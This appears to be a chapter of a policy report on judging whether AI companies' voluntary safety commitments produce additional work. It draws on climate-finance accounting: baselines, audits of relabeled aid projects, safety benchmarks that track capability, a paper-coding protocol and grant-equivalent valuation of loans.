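The OECD does not try to work out how much of this money is additional. One reason is that it has no agreed definition to apply. Another is that it produces these reports, as it has since 2015, at the request of donor countries that are also its members. *The OECD and Climate Finance*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, treats the OECD's silence on additionality as a reflection of what those members want. They set the budget of the OECD's staff, can comment on drafts, and know that other countries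 will use the figures to judge whether they kept their word. The OECD has also cautioned that it designed its statistics on climate-related aid to describe what donors were doing, not to measure progress on pledges.

### One increase, two answers

*How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, does the calculation that the OECD avoids. It starts with all official development assistance (ODA), which rose from $130 billion in 2009 to $186 billion in 2021. It then excludes spending that could never count as climate finance, such as administration, most debt relief and the cost of housing refugees inside the donor country. The remaining aid, which could serve climate purposes, rose from $103 billion to $143 billion.

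That is $40 billion more. But the donors' economies had also grown, and the aid was about 0.25 percent of their national income in both years. If they had kept giving the same share, the aid would have reached about $143 billion without any climate promise.

The donors claimed an estimated total of at least $46 billion in climate aid. They reported $37 billion in direct aid to other countries, and Oxfam estimates another $9 billion for development banks and similar bodies, counting only the part of each loan that is in effect given away.

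| Baseline | Aid expected in 2021 without the promise | Actual aid | Most that could be additional | Share of the $46 billion claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 level, in dollars | $103 billion | $143 billion | $40 billion | 87% |
| 2009 share of national income | About $143 billion | $143 billion | About zero | About 0% |

The $40 billion is an upper limit because it assumes that every extra dollar went to climate projects rather than to health or schools. The zero is approximate because rounding could hide a change of 0.01 percentage points in the share of income that donors give, which would be worth almost $6 billion.

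The think tank's author prefers the share of income, which measures the donor's effort, because the dollar measure lets a country claim additional aid while giving a shrinking part of what it earns. The dollar measure also has some merit because it shows what recipients get. A village that needs a flood wall is better off with more money, whatever has happened to the donor's economy.

A later estimate covers 2022, when donors first met the goal, and uses a wider measure of development finance that includes export credits and the full value of loans. According to the Center for Global Development's *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, this finance had grown by $67.2 billion since 2009. Gabbatiss (2024), in the Carbon Brief article *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, compared that increase with the $94.2 billion of public climate finance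 that the OECD counted for 2022. The remaining $27 billion must have come from existing aid. Total development finance had fallen from 0.45 to 0.44 percent of donors' income, so by that measure none of the climate money was additional.

The true amount taken from existing aid was probably more than $27 billion, because the calculation counts the whole increase in development finance as money that could have gone to climate. Donors gave Ukraine $18.8 billion in 2022, and only about 2 percent of that had a climate label.

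Ian Mitchell, who led the analysis, told Gabbatiss that "the very lowest bar" for new and additional money would be a $100 billion rise in total finance. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, replied that moving money is not always bad. A donor that stops paying for a coal plant and pays for solar power instead has done something useful without adding to its budget. That is a fair point about the value of the change, but it doesn't show that the money was additional.

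The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of donors. *Seeing Double* (Hattle 2023), a report for the charity CARE, compares two baselines for the $295 billion of public climate finance that 23 rich countries reported from 2011 to 2020. Of that money, 48 percent was additional to the countries' 2009 level of development finance, but only 7 percent came on top of the 0.7 percent target. The Netherlands gave an average of $5 per citizen per year above the target but nothing above its 2009 level. Switzerland gave $36 above its 2009 level but nothing above the target, which it never reached. In *Keeping a Big Promise*, which considers eight possible baselines, the share of the money pledged for 2010 to 2012 that was additional ranges from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the definition.

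### Four baselines and how to game them

A checker of AI promises can choose among four main baselines.

| Baseline | In its favor | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous level: the amount it did before | It needs only one earlier figure | Start from an unusually low year, or let ordinary growth produce the increase |
| Previous share: the same proportion of staff, spending or computing power | It allows for growth | Pick the most flattering total, or shrink the total by moving other staff to contractors |
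| Prior plans: what it already intended to do | It comes closest to the real question | Keep the plans private, or write modest ones just before promising |
| Similar actors that made no promise | It captures changes that affect everyone, such as new laws or cheaper methods | Choose a weak comparison |

The previous level is the easiest baseline to beat, especially over a long period. The Center for Global Development's *Baselines for the New Climate Goal*, by Mitchell and Edward Wickstead, projected that if donors kept giving the same share of their income, growth and inflation alone would raise climate finance from $116 billion in 2022 to $222 billion in 2035. They later found the 2035 figure to be about 2.5 percent too high. A target of $200 billion for 2035 would therefore have let donors give a smaller share of their income and still announce a large increase. Governments settled on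 at least $300 billion, but they also agreed to count more of the development banks' lending, so part of the apparent ambition comes from a wider definition. AI companies grow much faster than national economies, which makes a dollar or headcount target even easier to reach.

Plans can serve as a baseline only if they were made before the promise. In 2010, IIED's *Baseline for trust* proposed measuring climate finance against projections of the aid that donors would have given anyway. The available projections, however, date from 2021, when the OECD estimated future climate finance from donors' stated commitments. In 2022, donors reached a level the OECD had not expected until 2025. Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026) quotes the OECD as calling the results for 2022 to 2024 "significantly above" those projections. But donors made the 2021 commitments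 while trying to meet the $100 billion goal, so exceeding the projections doesn't show what they would have given without that promise.

Comparing an actor that made a promise with similar actors works only if some of them didn't make it. Rich donors made the climate promise jointly, so there are few similar countries to compare them with. Mitchell and Wickstead estimate that 12 other large economies, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, provide climate and development finance worth 0.06 percent of their income, against 0.29 percent for the rich donors. That gap mostly reflects differences in wealth and history, so it is little evidence that the promise worked, though a donor could cite it as proof.

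For AI, the best baseline depends on the promise. If a company promises a number of safety researchers, its hiring plan from before the promise is the best evidence of what it would have done anyway. Outsiders who can't see the plan should give results using both the previous level and the previous share as baselines.

### Sixty more people, or 25 fewer

Suppose an AI company has 400 employees, 40 of them in safety research, and promises to "significantly expand" its safety work. Two years later it has 1,250 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. All 100 do real safety research, so the increase doesn't come from relabeling other work.

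The company correctly announces that its safety staff has grown by 150 percent. A critic answers, also correctly, that safety researchers have fallen from 10 percent of the staff to 8 percent. At the old share, the company would have 125 safety researchers, 25 more than it has now.

Now suppose a hiring plan from before the promise called for 90 safety researchers by this date. Suppose also that at a similar company that made no promise, safety staff fell from 10 percent of all staff to 6 percent over the same two years. At 6 percent, a staff of 1,250 would include 75 safety staff.

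| Baseline | Safety staff expected without the promise | Compared with the actual 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous level | 40 | 60 more |
| Previous share | 125 | 25 fewer |
| Prior plan | 90 | 10 more |
| Similar company | 75 | 25 more |

The hiring plan is the most convincing of the four baselines because it is about this company and predates the promise. It suggests that the promise added about ten people. Even this estimate could be wrong, since without the promise the company might have cut the plan when money ran short or exceeded it after a good year.

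The share still matters because the safety team may have to test what other employees build. At the start there were nine other employees for every safety researcher, and now there are 11.5. If those employees are building more models, and each model needs testing, the safety team has fallen behind even though it has grown. Research that any developer can reuse doesn't lose value when the company hires more staff in other roles. A checker could therefore measure testing staff as a share of all employees and basic research staff by headcount.

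### Early and late signatories

The closest thing to a baseline comparison in the AI evidence is between the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues report average scores of 69.0 percent for the seven early signatories and 44.6 percent for the eight later ones. The later group's average is 42.9 percent when calculated from the company scores they list, because of the same inconsistencies that affect their overall average. Without the automatic points for marking content, the gap widens to about 67 versus 37 percent.

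Signing early probably doesn't explain the first group's better scores. The two groups signed less than two months apart, and the researchers scored them more than 15 months later, when such a short head start would make little difference. Wang and colleagues consider whether the early group had more time to publish evidence, but think it more likely that its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

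This is to be expected, given how the list was drawn up. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a July 2023 article, reports that the administration wrote the terms in consultation with technology leaders and that the companies may already have been following most of them. A company that helps write a promise is unlikely to include things it does not intend to do. The later signatories accepted a text that others had shaped, and several of them, such as Adobe and Palantir, are in a different business. The scores may therefore reflect which companies could sign without having to change much.

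Size and type of business seem to predict the score better than the date of signing, though the evidence is weak because it rests on one exception, Inflection. It signed in July with the leaders but scored 36.7 percent, the same as four companies in the later group. The other six early signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4 percent.

The Forum shows how hard it is to tell when a commitment began to have an effect. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* says the Forum's launch, five days after the White House announcement, makes the commitments more credible. Companies rarely set up an association in five days, so they must have been planning it before the announcement. They may have planned it because of the talks with the White House, in which case the promise had an effect before it was public. Or they may have wanted an association anyway and found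 the announcement a good moment to launch it.

### What the market already rewards

All 16 companies got the points for reporting what their models can do, which customers expect anyway, and for belonging to an information-sharing forum. All but Apple also say what their models should not be used for, which helps protect a company when a customer misuses its product. These three items belong in a score for follow-through because the companies promised them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the commitments changed what the companies did. Without them, the average score would fall from 52.5 to about 47 percent.

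Before scoring anyone, a checker can ask whether companies took each promised step before the promise and whether companies that never signed take it too. If both answers are yes, the step should not count as evidence that the promise worked.

There are exceptions. A company that already described its models' abilities before the promise might have begun to do so in more detail, or sooner, because of it. To catch this, the checker would have to compare the documents rather than just record that they exist.

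Items with little commercial reward are more informative. Only Anthropic got the point for a program to detect insider threats, and few customers choose a chatbot because its developer has one. If several signatories had started such programs soon after July 2023 and other companies had not, the promise would be a plausible cause. The comparison with other companies matters because a wave of thefts or a new insurance requirement could also have prompted the programs.

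### A better comparison

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing how much two groups changed rather than where they ended up. This method, called difference-in-differences, suits voluntary commitments well.

The checker would score signatories and companies that never signed on the same indicators at two dates, one before the talks with the White House began and one after the signing. Suppose the signatories rose from 40 to 60 percent and the others from 20 to 32 percent. The signatories gained 20 points, but the others gained 12 without signing, so the estimated effect of signing is 8 points. Comparing gains removes the signatories' 20-point head start from the estimate, along with most of the bias from better-prepared companies being more willing to sign.

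The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. The checker can test this by adding a still earlier date. If the future signatories were already improving faster in 2022, the 8 points may just continue that trend.

Several things would make this difficult for the White House commitments:

- Only 16 companies signed, so one unusual company could change the result.
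- Most leading American developers signed, and those that did not were often younger, smaller or based abroad. xAI was founded only in 2023 and has no earlier record to score.
- Companies that did not sign may have copied those that did. The comparison would then understate the effect.
- Seven companies outside the White House group, including Mistral AI and xAI, made similar promises at Seoul in May 2024. A clean comparison has to end before then, after only about ten months.
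- Signing may have led companies to publish more about work they were already doing. Scores from public documents would rise even if the work stayed the same.

Checkers can partly address the last problem by checking when the work began as well as when the document was published. For example, a company may publish a page in 2024 about a security program it started in 2021.

Nobody appears to have done such a study. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at one point in time. Someone else could start by applying their published criteria to old versions of company pages, many of which survive in web archives. This would give only a rough estimate of change, but that would be better evidence of additionality than a precise score for a single date.

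### Promises that prevent a retreat

All of these comparisons test for an increase. A defender of voluntary commitments can reply that a promise may work by stopping a company from cutting back later. For example, a developer that already tests its models thoroughly might promise to continue. If a competitor then releases a model early, and the developer finishes its tests anyway because it had promised to, the promise has added something. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because the developer's testing did not change.

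This is a serious objection, particularly for promises to keep doing what a company already does. It could also excuse any promise that produced no change, since a company can always say that things would otherwise have got worse. To test it, a checker needs to find a time when companies were tempted to cut back and see whether those that had promised kept up the practice more often than those that had not.

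Climate Action Network International's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) points to steep cuts in foreign aid since 2024. Total climate finance still rose in 2024, mainly because of private investment, which grew by $7.6 billion according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). But Argus Media reports that public climate finance given directly by one country to another fell by about an eighth, from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion. If donors cut their other aid by much more than an eighth, the climate promise may have protected part of the budget. In that case, the protection would have come at the expense of health and education, so the promise could have preserved climate finance without preserving aid as a whole.

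Promises do not always hold under such pressure. Hattle notes that Britain was giving 0.7 percent of its national income in aid, as it had long promised, but cut this to 0.5 percent from 2021. The promise may still have delayed the cut.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies say they intend to keep their commitments until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". Laws such as California's SB 53 cover only some of those issues, so on most points a company that cuts back today is retreating from a promise that still applies.

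Companies soon had more temptation to drop the practices they had promised. In January 2025, a new administration took office and rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The companies' commitments still stood, but the administration that had obtained them was no longer in office to ask about them. The existing scores stop on December 31, 2024, three weeks before the change, which makes them a good starting point. Someone could score the same companies again on the same indicators and list every point each company has lost, then do the same for companies that never signed, using archived pages for the earlier date. If the signatories dropped fewer practices, especially costly ones, that would support the claim that their promises kept those practices in place.

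A company's internal records would be stronger evidence. If meeting minutes show that managers wanted to skip a test but kept it because of the commitment, then the commitment mattered. A company that says a commitment stopped it from dropping a practice should be able to name the practice and say when it considered dropping it.

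## Telling new activity from old activity under a new name

A company can exceed almost any baseline by relabeling existing work as the kind it promised to expand. The best evidence on how often relabeling happens comes from foreign aid, where donor governments label their own projects as climate-related and publish short descriptions that outsiders can compare with the labels.

### How donors label their own projects

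Since 1998, donors that report to the OECD have given their aid projects Rio markers, named after the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. A project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective, and 0 if it is neither. The first climate marker covered only mitigation (cuts in emissions). A second, for adaptation to climate change, followed in 2010.

The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 matters for additionality. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance reporting* explains that a project scored 2 would not have happened without its climate aim, while a project scored 1 would have happened anyway, but the donor changed it to serve the climate as well. Since 2009, the share of direct aid with either score has risen from 7 to 27 percent. Nearly all of that increase came from projects scored 1, the score that leaves more room for judgment.

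Junghans and Harmeling (2012) point out in *Different Tales from Different Countries* that the person who picks the score may be a project manager, a climate expert or a clerk with little information, and that OECD officials do not double-check it. Donors also have a reason to score their projects generously. A government has to cut something else to pay for a new climate project, but it can relabel an old one for free, and voters will rarely notice.

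### What the audits found

In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) checked the climate labels that 21 donors had given their projects. They searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects from 1995 to 2008 for words such as "solar" and "flood", then read the matches and discarded most of them. For example, "rehabilitation" sometimes referred to war victims rather than power plants. They also reread 8,854 projects that had a climate label but that their search had missed.

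Donors had labeled 10,414 projects as climate-related. Of these, 4,321 were relevant to the climate, 3,226 clearly were not, and 2,867 had descriptions with too little detail to judge. The clear errors included a Belgian "Love movie festival" and an American study of elephant calls.

Using data up to 2007, Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that donors overstated their mitigation aid more when Green parties held more seats in parliament, and less when the government leaned left. These effects were small, and confusion explains many of the other labeling errors. For example, officials often labeled adaptation projects, although the marker did not yet cover them. They also failed to label more than half of the projects that were about mitigation, which an audit of only the labeled projects would not have revealed.

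In a larger audit, *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) examined 63,195 projects that 28 donors labeled as climate-related between 2002 and 2018. They found that 48.6 percent of the projects were not climate-related. Bayramoglu and colleagues had reported a share of 60.7 percent by value in an earlier presentation of the work. They sorted the OECD's 206 activity codes by relevance, searched project descriptions in five languages, and read 1,620 projects that contained the word "climate" but had otherwise failed the test.

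The two results are closer than they look. The older audit found that 31 percent of the labels were clearly wrong. Leaving out the unclear projects raises that to 43 percent, and counting them as wrong raises it to 59 percent. Bayramoglu and colleagues do not list a category for unclear projects, so donors that described their projects poorly probably got worse results.

### How reliable keyword and machine coding are

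Machine learning makes it possible to check far more projects, but the programs learn from human judgments and repeat their faults. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues reassessed all 5,200 projects that donors had labeled as adaptation for 2012 and called the labels "almost entirely unreliable". In *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2023) trained a language model on 4,757 of that team's judgments. The model's answers matched the team's about 90 percent of the time.

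This result may overstate the model's reliability, because the team had read only the short descriptions. Experts working for the charity CARE had assessed 117 other projects using detailed project information. They judged that donors had overstated 22 percent of them, while the model classed 54 percent as overstated. When Borst and colleagues ran the model on 46,280 projects from five large donors, it classed 75 percent as overstated. After they corrected for the gap between the model and the experts, the estimate fell to 32 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 48 percent.

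The length and language of the project descriptions also affected the results. Japan's descriptions had a median of 78 characters, against 315 for the other donors, which may explain part of its high rate. For French projects from 2014, the model classified 83 percent as overstated using the French text and 34 percent using a machine translation into English.

| Audit | Labeled projects | How they were checked | Share with an overstated or wrong label |
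|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414, both kinds, 1995–2008 | Keywords, then reading | 31%, and another 28% unclear |
| Junghans and Harmeling | 6,107, adaptation, first full data set | 49 key terms, then reading by a single coder | 65% unrelated to adaptation |
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | 63,195, both kinds, 2002–2018 | Activity codes, keywords, some reading | 48.6% |
| Borst and colleagues | 46,280, adaptation, 2010–2019 | Language model, corrected against experts | 32% (75% before correction) |

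Every audit found a great deal of mislabeling, but none can give an exact rate. Anyone classifying AI papers from their abstracts should expect the same problem, because a short text can omit relevant work as easily as it can make irrelevant work seem relevant.

### Three tests for relabeling

To find out whether an increase is real, a checker has to look at change over time. A wrong label does not prove relabeling, since the donor may have made the same mistake every year. The Center for Global Development's *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020) examines changes in mitigation aid over time in three ways.

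1. **Does the label grow faster than the matching activities?** Donors give every project a code for the type of work, and 11 of the 223 codes, such as wind energy, are especially relevant to mitigation. From 2010, the share of aid labeled as mitigation rose from 7.8 to 13.2 percent, but the share under those 11 codes did not rise.
2. **Does the label grow faster than the matching words?** The share of aid with descriptions containing words such as "renewable" or "emissions" did not noticeably increase either.
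3. **Does the same project change its label midway?** Britain's development finance company, CDC, had no climate label before 2015. By 2018, all of Britain's contributions to it had one.

A Japanese-funded railway in Bangkok shows how much the third kind of change can distort a total. Its stated purpose was always to relieve traffic congestion. From 2010 to 2012 Japan labeled almost none of its spending on the railway as climate aid, and from 2016 to 2018 it labeled all of it. (The Center's text prints "billion" for the two spending figures, but its chart is in millions.)

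| | 2010–2012 | 2016–2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | $548 million | $965 million | $417 million |
| Spending labeled as climate aid | Almost none | $965 million | About $965 million |

The other $548 million of the apparent increase came from the new label. Whether a railway should count as climate aid is a separate question. The increase would have been $417 million if Japan had always counted it, and zero if Japan had never done so.

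The main defense of such changes is that donors may really have adapted their projects to climate aims. CDC did move toward solar and wind power, and in 2014 it committed to considering climate change in every investment. The Center accepts that adapting projects may be worthwhile, but argues that at most the extra cost of adapting them is new climate money. The defense is weaker for a British education program in Pakistan that gained a mitigation label in 2015, because neither the project descriptions nor the business case mentions mitigation. Britain counted only about a tenth of that program's 2017 spending in its climate report to the UN, so the label overstates how much of the program Britain claimed as climate spending.

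A label can also spread because officials check more carefully whether it applies. In 2009, donors did not assess $37.4 billion of aid for climate relevance, and some of it would have qualified. Development Initiatives estimates that reported climate aid rose about fivefold from 2009 to 2022, but that the rise would be a little under threefold if the unassessed aid had contained the usual share of climate projects.

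Development Initiatives also compared different years using a single definition. It trained a model on the projects that Britain's foreign ministry labeled as climate-related in 2022, then used the model to label earlier projects by the same standard. Official figures showed a 34 percent increase since 2016, but the increase was only 7 percent with the 2022 standard applied throughout.

### Applying the tests to AI companies

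AI companies have no shared codes for classifying their activities, so a checker has to supply them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. The checker could apply the same criteria to later papers and see whether the number that meet them has grown as fast as the number the companies call safety research.

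The criteria have to stay the same because definitions vary widely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts work that makes models more reliable, before or after release, as safety research. By that definition, a company that publishes more on fixing product errors is doing more safety research. The totals also depend on how papers are assigned to companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers if one author from the company is enough, but far fewer if each paper is assigned only to its main institution.

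Counting words is the weakest of the three tests, because a company that knows about the test can add "safety" to its abstracts and job titles. Relying on titles alone is weaker still. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* used a language model to sort publications by title, and warned that the link between this measure and what it was meant to capture was "dubious".

The third test is the most useful for judging staffing changes. If a company moves 30 people into a team with "safety" in its name, the checker can compare their job descriptions, publications and tasks before and after the move. If their work has changed too, the company should be able to say when and by how much, and the checker can count the changed part as new activity.

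Product moderation and ordinary security are harder to classify because they do protect people. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons should count toward a promise about catastrophic risks, but removing hate speech from a chatbot's answers should not. Similarly, every software company protects its customers' passwords, while guarding model weights against theft is a specific promise that AI companies have made. Some work, such as a system that controls access to the whole network, serves both routine needs and a specific commitment, and it should be classified separately.

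### Safety scores that rise with ability

Test results can also have misleading labels. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They say it can happen because people treat anything from a safety team as safety research, because companies want good publicity, or because researchers want grants.

They then tested whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured anything separate from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and combined them into one ability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most. This mix accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety score, and calculated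 how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, zero means the rankings are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
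| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less social bias | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

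Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. A company could raise these scores just by training a larger model, which it would do anyway, and then report the result as progress on safety. Better scores on sycophancy or jailbreak benchmarks are more convincing evidence of progress, because more capable models tended to do worse on them.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability, an improvement is poor evidence that a safety promise had any effect. The property being measured can still matter, since people benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. To judge one company's claim, a checker can ask for scores from the same model with and without the safety technique, which keeps general ability roughly constant.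 Ren and colleagues doubt that this can work as a norm for the whole field, because researchers have dropped similar norms before.

Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models from early 2024 and before. Later work suggests that the correlations depend heavily on the choice of models and scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model has to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated strongly with a test of general knowledge (0.76), but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated only weakly with it (0.16). A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score. The team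 also found that two benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models (−0.64), but not across 18 (0.02).

Other researchers have questioned what safety benchmarks measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks already known and defined. They also note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. This fits the negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found, so a company cannot assume its next model will be safer because it is more capable.

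### A protocol for 100 papers

Suppose a company promised in early 2025 to do more research on severe risks. It published 50 papers in 2024 and labeled 10 of them as safety research. In 2026 it published 50 again and labeled 25 that way. It announces that its safety research has grown by 150 percent.

The checker first writes down the definitions, before opening any of the papers:

- **Safety:** the main aim is to measure or reduce a severe risk named in the company's safety framework.
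- **Both:** the paper has that aim, but also seeks to make the model more capable or the product better in ways customers would pay for.
- **Other:** everything else, including ordinary security and product moderation.
- **Unclear:** the paper does not give enough information to decide.

The class for work that serves both aims needs a careful definition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) puts papers that contain keywords from both safety and ethics in a "mixed" class, which held 609 of 6,442 papers. This method is quick to apply, but it classifies papers by vocabulary. Here the coders have to judge a paper's purpose from its methods and results, so they need the full text. Before they start coding, they try the definitions on ten papers from another company and settle any difficult cases.

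They then classify all 100 papers, not just the 35 with the company's label, because the company may have left relevant work unlabeled in 2024. Before they start, someone else removes the dates, the company's labels and the authors' teams, so that nobody counts a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. They will still be able to tell from the references roughly when each paper appeared.

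Two people code every paper separately and agree on 82. The first puts 32 papers in "safety", 15 in "both", 47 in "other" and 6 in "unclear". The second has 30, 16, 49 and 5. With those totals, they would agree on about 35 papers by chance:

(0.32 × 0.30) + (0.15 × 0.16) + (0.47 × 0.49) + (0.06 × 0.05) ≈ 0.35

Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.72, which is fairly good agreement. Of the 18 disagreements, 13 involve the "both" class. A third person settles all 18, and the checker publishes the original answers along with the final ones.

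| | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's safety label | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Safety | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| Unclear | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The company labeled 15 more papers in 2026 than in 2024, but it published three more safety papers, or six more if papers with both aims count. Of the 25 papers it labeled in 2026, 16 are safety research, six serve both aims, two are unrelated and one is unclear. It left five safety papers unlabeled in 2024 and only one in 2026. Part of the apparent growth therefore came from more complete labeling, which is not dishonest but adds no new research.

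A language model could do the first round of screening when there are thousands of papers. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), two models decided which papers to keep for closer study and agreed on 98 percent of them (kappa 0.89). But two models can make the same mistake, so people should still check a random sample, including papers that both models rejected. They can then correct the total as Borst and colleagues did.

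The five unclear papers also limit what the checker can conclude. If all three from 2024 were safety research and neither of the two from 2026 was, the number of safety papers did not grow. If the reverse is true, it grew by five. The checker can send the company those five titles and ask what the work was for.

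## Valuing promises of money and computing power: lessons from aid statistics

After a checker removes relabeled activity from a total, someone still has to value the rest. A government that lends $100 hands over as much money as one that gives $100, but it expects to be repaid. Aid donors have argued for decades about how to count such loans. AI companies' promises of money, computing power and credits raise similar problems, and there are far fewer rules for counting them.

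### What donors may count as aid

The OECD's committee of donor countries created official development assistance (ODA) in 1969 as a measure of each donor's effort. To count, a transaction had to be "concessional in character", meaning that the donor gave away something of value. A year later the United Nations set its ODA target of 0.7 percent of national income, so the definition determined which donors met it.

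Donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). In real terms, this was 23.1 percent less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. Critics object to three items in the total.

| Item | Amount in 2025 | Share of ODA | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and supporting refugees inside the donor country | $23.0 billion | 13.2% | No money reaches a poorer country |
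| Private sector instruments, such as loans to companies, shares and guarantees | $4.6 billion | 2.6% | The donor may make a profit |
| Debt relief | $0.4 billion | 0.2% | The donor may already have claimed credit for the risk of not being repaid |

Refugee costs are by far the largest of the three. The spending is real and helps people who need it, but it rises and falls with the number of arrivals. It peaked in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since dropped by 36.8 percent.

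### How a discount rate changes the size of a gift

Donors used to count loans as cash flows. They reported the whole loan as aid when they paid it out, subtracted the principal as the borrower repaid it, and ignored the interest. A fully repaid loan therefore added up to zero, whether the donor had charged 1 percent interest or 5 percent.

In 2014 the committee agreed to count the grant equivalent instead, which is the part of a loan that the donor in effect gives away. The new method took effect with the figures for 2018. The donor subtracts the present value of the expected repayments, meaning what they are worth today, from the sum lent. Present value depends on a discount rate. At 7 percent, a payment of $107 due in a year is worth $100 now.

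Suppose a donor lends $100 for ten years at 3 percent, and the borrower repays the principal at the end. The borrower pays $3 a year and then the $100. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the ten interest payments are worth $21.1 today and the final $100 is worth $50.8:

100 − (21.1 + 50.8) ≈ $28

At 4 percent, the same payments are worth more today, so the gift is smaller:

100 − (24.3 + 67.6) ≈ $8

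The loan is the same in both cases. If the donor can itself borrow at 4 percent, the loan costs it about $8, not counting the risk that the borrower will not repay.

The committee set its discount rates at 6, 7 or 9 percent, depending on the borrowing country's income. Each rate is a 5 percent base rate taken from the International Monetary Fund plus a margin for risk.

| Discount rate | Borrower | Gift in the $100 loan |
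|---|---|---|
| 6% | Upper-middle-income country | $22 |
| 7% | Lower-middle-income country | $28 |
| 9% | Least developed or other low-income country | $39, which is too little to count |

The last row shows one way the reform is stricter. A loan to one of the poorest countries counts as aid only if at least 45 percent of it is a gift, so the loan in that row would not count. It would have counted under the old rules, which used a 10 percent discount rate and a 25 percent threshold.

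### Scott's and Cutts's objections, and the replies

Simon Scott headed the OECD division responsible for these statistics from 2007 to 2015 and became their best-known critic. In Devpolicy's *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure*, he argues that a grant equivalent is credible only if the donor calculates it with current market rates. The fixed rates ignore a loan's currency, its length and the actual risk of lending to the borrowing country. The size of the error therefore varies between donors, and no standard adjustment can correct it.

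Steve Cutts, an independent consultant, co-wrote the charity Oxfam's 2026 estimate of climate finance and advised on how to value loans for it. In it, Kowalzig and colleagues replaced the fixed rates with each donor's long-term borrowing costs plus a margin for default. Measured this way, donors' effort in direct climate loans in 2024 was about 82 percent of the figure from the OECD's method. The gap was widest for Japan, where the gift share of an average concessional loan was 41.9 percent instead of 69.7 percent.

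The OECD replies that the committee knowingly chose stability over precision. If discount rates followed the market, a loan might count as aid one year and not the next, which would make aid budgets hard to plan. The OECD also notes that the new rates are lower than the old 10 percent, and that loans make up less than a tenth of aid. In 2025 the new method raised total ODA by 1.6 percent compared with the cash-flow method, but it raised Japan's by 19.9 percent and lowered Canada's by 28.5 percent.

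Stability is a good reason to fix the rates, but it doesn't justify setting them this high, since a fixed rate of 4 percent would be just as stable. The small change in the total doesn't show that the rates are right either, because the cash-flow method used for comparison has its own faults.

Scott objects that donors who forgive loans count the same risk twice. The discount rate already includes a margin for the risk of default, which makes the gift look larger from the start, and the donor claims credit again if it later forgives the loan. The OECD denies that this is double counting, because donors may count only the additional concession and the total is capped. Kowalzig and colleagues also include a risk margin in their method, but warn that it works only if donors do not later count relief on the same loans as climate finance.

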